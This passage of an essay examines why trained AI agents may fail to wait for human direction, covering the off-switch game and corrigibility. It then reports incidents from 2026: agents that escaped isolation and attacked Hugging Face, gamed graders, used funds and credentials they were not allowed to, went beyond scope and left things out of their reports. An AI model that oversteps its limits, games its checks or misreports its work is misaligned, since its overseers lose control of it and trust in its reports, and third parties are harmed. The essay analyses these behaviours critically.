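By most accounts, Perimeter would have waited for its officers because its designers gave it no way to launch without them. An excavator's limits work similarly. Its stop switch cuts the power regardless of what the digging software has calculated, and its geofence is a set of coordinates that an engineer can read and test. Even when developers train part of the software, as Baidu did, the switch and the fence stay outside the trained part. Human direction of such a machine can weaken because supervisors are tired, owners want to save money or commanders are in a hurry, but not because of anything the machine does.

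Developers have to train an AI agent built on a language model to wait for direction. They set it many tasks, reward the behaviour they like, and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it usually asks for permission when it should. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe AIs as "grown, not crafted" in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers can observe an agent's behaviour in tests, but they cannot yet reliably identify the rule it has learned. An agent that asks permission in 10,000 tests may have learned to ask whenever an action is risky, or only when the situation resembles a test.

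### Acting on predicted approval

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building deference into the way an agent chooses its actions. A *goal-directed* agent picks the action it expects to produce the best outcome. An *approval-directed* agent would estimate how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, and take the one with the highest expected rating.

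Suppose such an agent is running the drainage job and a sensor picks up something hard below the trench. The agent could keep digging, dig around it, or stop and call the surveyor. If it expects the overseer to rate these options 2, 5 and 9 out of 10, it calls the surveyor. Nobody had to work out in advance what an undamaged gas pipe is worth. The overseer would presumably rate disabling the stop switch very low, so the agent would leave the switch alone.

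Christiano also expected mistakes in this design to do less harm. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who would correct it. If a bored overseer rates an approval-directed agent carelessly, the agent just does sloppy work, which she will probably notice. The agent can also change its own design, or answer to a better-informed overseer, if she approves.

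The weakness is that the agent takes only actions it expects the overseer to recognise as good. An approval-directed chess program would play moves that look strong to its overseer, and would lose to a program that plays strong moves whether or not the overseer can recognise them. Christiano's remedy was to improve the overseer and the agent together in small steps, so that the overseer always stays slightly ahead. But some actions may work for reasons she cannot follow, such as a complicated pattern in millions of past cases. If she refuses them all, a rival's less cautious agent will outperform hers, but if she approves them on trust, she is no longer checking what the agent does.

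An agent that searches hard enough for high ratings may also find an action whose description misleads the overseer, like the plans that Armstrong thought people would never want to refuse. Christiano answered that the agent could also choose its reasoning steps by her approval. It would then not look for errors in her ratings, because she would disapprove of the search. One critic objected that this only moves the errors down a level. That seems fair, since the design would then depend on predicting well how she would rate thousands of small steps that she never sees.

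Even an honest, attentive overseer can lead an agent to take a dangerous risk by rating its actions on the wrong scale. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that its overseer knows whether it will. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If she instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to the detour and 0 to falling in the river, the agent takes the detour, because its expected rating is 0.995 and that of driving across is still 0.99.

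### The off-switch game

Christiano's agent defers because it predicts that its overseer would approve. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would do better by deferring even if nobody rated its actions. Their imaginary robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to her, where *U* may be positive or negative, and it has three options:

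- It can act at once and give her no chance to stop it. This is worth *E[U]*, the average of *U* over all the possibilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait, leaving her free to allow the action or switch the robot off.

If she is a perfect judge, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore produces whichever is larger, *U* or 0, which mathematicians write as max(*U*, 0). That number is never below *U* and never below 0, so its average cannot be below the average of *U* or below 0:

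*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

Suppose the action is a new route for the drain. The robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the route is worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10.

| Option | If the route is good (60%) | If the route is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the person removes a 40 per cent chance of losing 10. Her decision is valuable because it depends on whether the route is good. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of the route, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to protect its switch from lightning.

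### A confident machine and a fallible person

Real supervisors make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the route is good or bad. A good route then goes ahead with probability 0.6 × (1 − *e*), and a bad one with probability 0.4 × *e*, so waiting is worth:

*0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e*

Acting at once is still worth 2, so waiting is better only while *e* is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the route is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*. Waiting is then better only if the person is wrong less than one time in 20.

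| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In each row, the break-even error rate equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, so the robot gains by deferring only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A more confident machine therefore has less reason to defer to a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. That is obviously right for a toddler, but a machine much more capable than adults could apply the same reasoning to them.

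The robot's confidence may also be misplaced. Suppose it estimates that 95 per cent of its routes are good when only 60 per cent are, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it acts. The actual values are 2 for acting and 5 for waiting.

Approval fatigue weakens the case for waiting in another way. A supervisor might allow every good action but catch only 13.6 per cent of the bad ones, the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers refused. If the machine is 95 per cent confident that its action is good, waiting for her is worth about 9.07 and acting is worth 9. Almost any loss from delay would outweigh that difference.

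Designers could keep the robot deferential by making it less sure of itself, but only up to a point. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it worse at choosing, and the loss grew when it had more actions available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this trade-off as a fine balance. In a later version of the game, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfectly rational person refrains from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even that uncertainty is not always sufficient.

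The game also leaves out other ways to learn. If the robot can find out whether the route is good without asking the person, it may do best to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. The game also starts from a machine that is already trying to benefit the person. A trained agent pursuing a high test score gains nothing from learning that the person would rather it stopped.

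### Corrigibility, and deference as a rule

One reply is to design a machine that accepts correction however confident it is. In 2015, Soares and colleagues called agents that let people switch them off *corrigible*, and tried to produce this behaviour by adjusting what the agent counts as success. Suppose a robot expects a score of 9 if it carries on. If its designers give it exactly 9 whenever somebody switches it off, it loses nothing by stopping and has no reason to resist.

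A robot that is indifferent to being switched off also has no reason to keep the switch working, so it will leave a broken switch unrepaired if fixing it takes effort. If the designers credit it with 10 instead, it will have a reason to press the switch itself. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

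Developers can also train an agent to defer as a rule, without calculating whether to defer in each case. For example, the rule could be never to go beyond its assigned scope without asking. A bank clerk who needs a second signature on large payments follows a similar rule, getting the signature even when she is certain the payment is correct. The off-switch result applies to machines that choose by comparing expected values, and a trained agent may not choose that way.

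This reply seems the more practical of the two, and companies already use it. But the agent learns the rule from examples, while much of its other training rewards finishing the job. It may follow the rule in ordinary cases and still conclude in an unusual one that the rule doesn't apply.

### "Tools want to become agents"

A machine that only gives advice, like Karnofsky's tool AI, takes no actions, so it can't act before it is told to. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that such a tool might not stay limited to advice. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to repair a city's drains with the resources she controls, which include the tool itself. If it is better than her staff at running projects, the highest-scoring plan may be to let it run this one, and the more capable the tool is, the better that plan looks. The plan could also do this without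 openly putting the tool in charge, by having her consult it so often that she ends up following its advice on everything.

The "want" in the title is shorthand, since the argument assumes only a thorough search for good plans. One reader objected that tools are passive, and that a tool told to do a limited task and stop will stop. Armstrong answered that stopping after suggesting a plan does not affect what the plan contains. He is right, but a person still has to adopt the plan, and if she notices that it gives the tool a larger role, she can reject it.

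Another reader expected advanced tools to develop gradually from earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents, and asked why a sudden change should be expected. Armstrong had a toy case in which the argument worked, but accepted that it would take much longer to find out how far it applies to real systems. The argument therefore shows that a tool could turn itself into an agent, but gives little indication of how likely that is.

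Another commenter better anticipated what happened, asking how to keep *people* from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. Companies have since turned language models into agents by giving them access to files, browsers and payments. They did this because customers wanted the work done, without needing a model to recommend it.

### Whether training for success produces drive

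Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them. They argue that training AI systems to be more effective also makes them more driven, because systems that persist through obstacles succeed more often. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem, though neither its users nor Anthropic wanted it to cheat. Users reported that it sometimes hid the cheating.

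Suppose an agent is trained with a rule that gives it 1 point for each task the grader marks as solved and 0 otherwise, and some of the tasks are impossible. Stopping honestly on an impossible task always scores 0, while a cheat that gets past the grader one time in 50 scores 0.02 on average. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores better, so over many rounds it can favour cheating over stopping.

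The best objection is that the same process can teach an agent to stop. Suppose the developers give 1 point for work that passes the grader, 0.3 points for stopping and reporting a problem, and nothing otherwise. Cheating then scores higher on average than stopping only if it gets past the grader more than 30 per cent of the time. But the agent will also score higher on average by giving up on a solvable task that it has only a 20 per cent chance of finishing. The developers could avoid this by rewarding stopping only on impossible tasks, but those are sometimes hard to identify, because even the people who wrote a task may not know that it is impossible.

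Persistence on a task is also far from a drive for survival or power. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in pursuit of the task it had been given. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares' view could answer that an agent with a general habit of getting past obstacles may come to treat its supervisor as one. That is plausible, but cheating on a programming test is weak evidence for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that companies are deliberately making their systems act more independently, since users and investors want agents. This supports their forecast but weakens the claim that drive is an unavoidable by-product, because a company can remove a feature it chose to add if it is willing to lose the sales.

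### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

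Part of the cause was a faulty test that unintentionally included impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. The agents also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later test, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its public product.

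OpenAI's monitoring software was not running on these tests either. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant those findings were.

The impossible tasks explain why the agents started looking for another way to pass, but not why they kept attacking another company after recognising that the attack was outside their assignment. METR found that the most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers. It didn't, so most of them already had an answer that would have passed without the attack.

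Many of the agents were fairly good at waiting for permission from one another. They set up holds and vetoes, and often respected them. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, without checking whether the other agent had the right to give it.

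Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". This is encouraging, but it also shows that learned restraint works only some of the time, whereas a stop switch should work every time. If 99 per cent of 1,200 agents had kept to their instructions, 12 would still have broken them, and those 12 could have passed what they found to others. The Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They experimented with falsifying their own records, but mostly to fool the scorer.

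It is still unclear how far training caused this behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating by probing its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, Yoshua Bengio also suspects training, since a grader that fails to notice cheating rewards it and makes it more likely next time. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs were responsible.

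OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove confidential information. The investigators relied heavily on error-prone AI agents to read the transcripts and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### Faulty set-ups and disregarded instructions

Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. By May 2026, METR's database held 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. Stories about "rogue agents" often fail to distinguish cases where people set up the test or the permissions badly from cases where the agent disregarded a limit it had apparently understood, although the two problems need different remedies.

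Unclear permissions can lead an agent to act without asking, even in ordinary use. Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and sent the buyer the reviewer's pickup address. The reviewer had expected Muse to ask first, but found that he had chosen "Always" in its permission settings. Muse did what the settings allowed, and the remedy is a clearer prompt, which Meta has promised.

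A case from June 2026 is closer to plain disregard. An OpenAI model needed test currency, which has no monetary value, and could not get it in the usual way. It found someone else's account, considered whether using the funds was ethical, decided they were effectively abandoned, and spent some. Its final report omitted their source. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports OpenAI's conclusion that a model might act on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting the owner's permission. This is much like the behavior of the confident robot in the off-switch game, which acts because it expects the answer to be yes.

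Financiarul describes another agent that knew it was not allowed to use the web but used it anyway through outside services. It kept developing this method after finding another way to answer, and even after finishing the task, so an impossible task cannot explain the behaviour. This is some of the better evidence for the claim about drive, although it is a single case.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it continued after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards and warned that the model may have behaved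 differently because it recognised a simulation. The comparison is still worrying because the newer, more capable model stayed within its limits less often.

| Case | Fault in the set-up or permissions | Limit that the agent disregarded |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Impossible tasks; safeguards and monitoring missing | Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope |
| Muse's keyboard sale | User had chosen "Always" without realising what it covered | None |
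| Test currency | Agent had live internet access | Considered the owner's permission, then went ahead without it |
| Forbidden web access | Isolation had a gap | Knew that it was not allowed to use the web |
| British tests of GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards off on purpose | Explicit limits on scope, in some runs |

Almost every row includes a fault in the set-up, so better engineering would have prevented much of the harm. But in most rows the agent also went past a limit that it had been told about or had identified itself.

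Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes agents that were answering ordinary research questions. One fetched data from the US Census Bureau using developer credentials it had found online. The data was public, but the agent had no permission to use the credentials.

Nobody can yet say how often AI agents act without authorisation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and expects its review of the records to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Outsiders also depend largely on the companies to disclose such activity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a wiki only after Reuters had written about it.

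### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the new model sometimes went beyond what its user had authorised without checking back, and it reported its actions less accurately than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

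The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. The scoring example has the same trade-off, since a reward for stopping makes an agent less likely to cheat but more likely to give up. One model cannot show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model, look for the cause and retrain it to reward the right behaviour, which suggests that the company hopes the trade-off can be avoided.

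The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch because a model does not wait for direction well enough. But it came after months of embarrassing disclosures, and OpenAI set and applied the standard itself.

### Putting the limits back outside the machine

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software flagged this after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. In August, the company had told staff to pause any activity that triggered its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Either this alert was not in the most severe category, or staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

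OpenAI paused this kind of training and resumed it on 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it had barred its most advanced models from the internet during training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The models now train on simulated sites and stored copies of web pages. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier.

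OpenAI now requires the limits on an agent's access to withstand sustained attempts by the agent to break them, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. This makes the limits on an agent in training more like an excavator's geofence, which does not depend on what the digging software has learned. It is a sensible response to the incidents, because such a limit works equally well whether the agent is confused, overconfident or determined to cheat. But its reliability depends on the people who build it. When OpenAI had agents try to escape, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the company's own settings.

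Isolation is also burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that fully separating AI data centres from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, and he doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden on a company that did it alone. OpenAI's use of stored web pages may avoid some of that burden, although a model that has practised only on copies may be worse at using the real internet.

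Customers will still want agents that can book flights, answer email and pay bills, all of which require a live connection. Limits outside the agent can help there too. A bank can refuse any payment above $500, however confident the agent is that its owner would approve. But the bank can't tell whether the owner wanted a $400 payment, so for smaller payments she still depends on the agent to ask.
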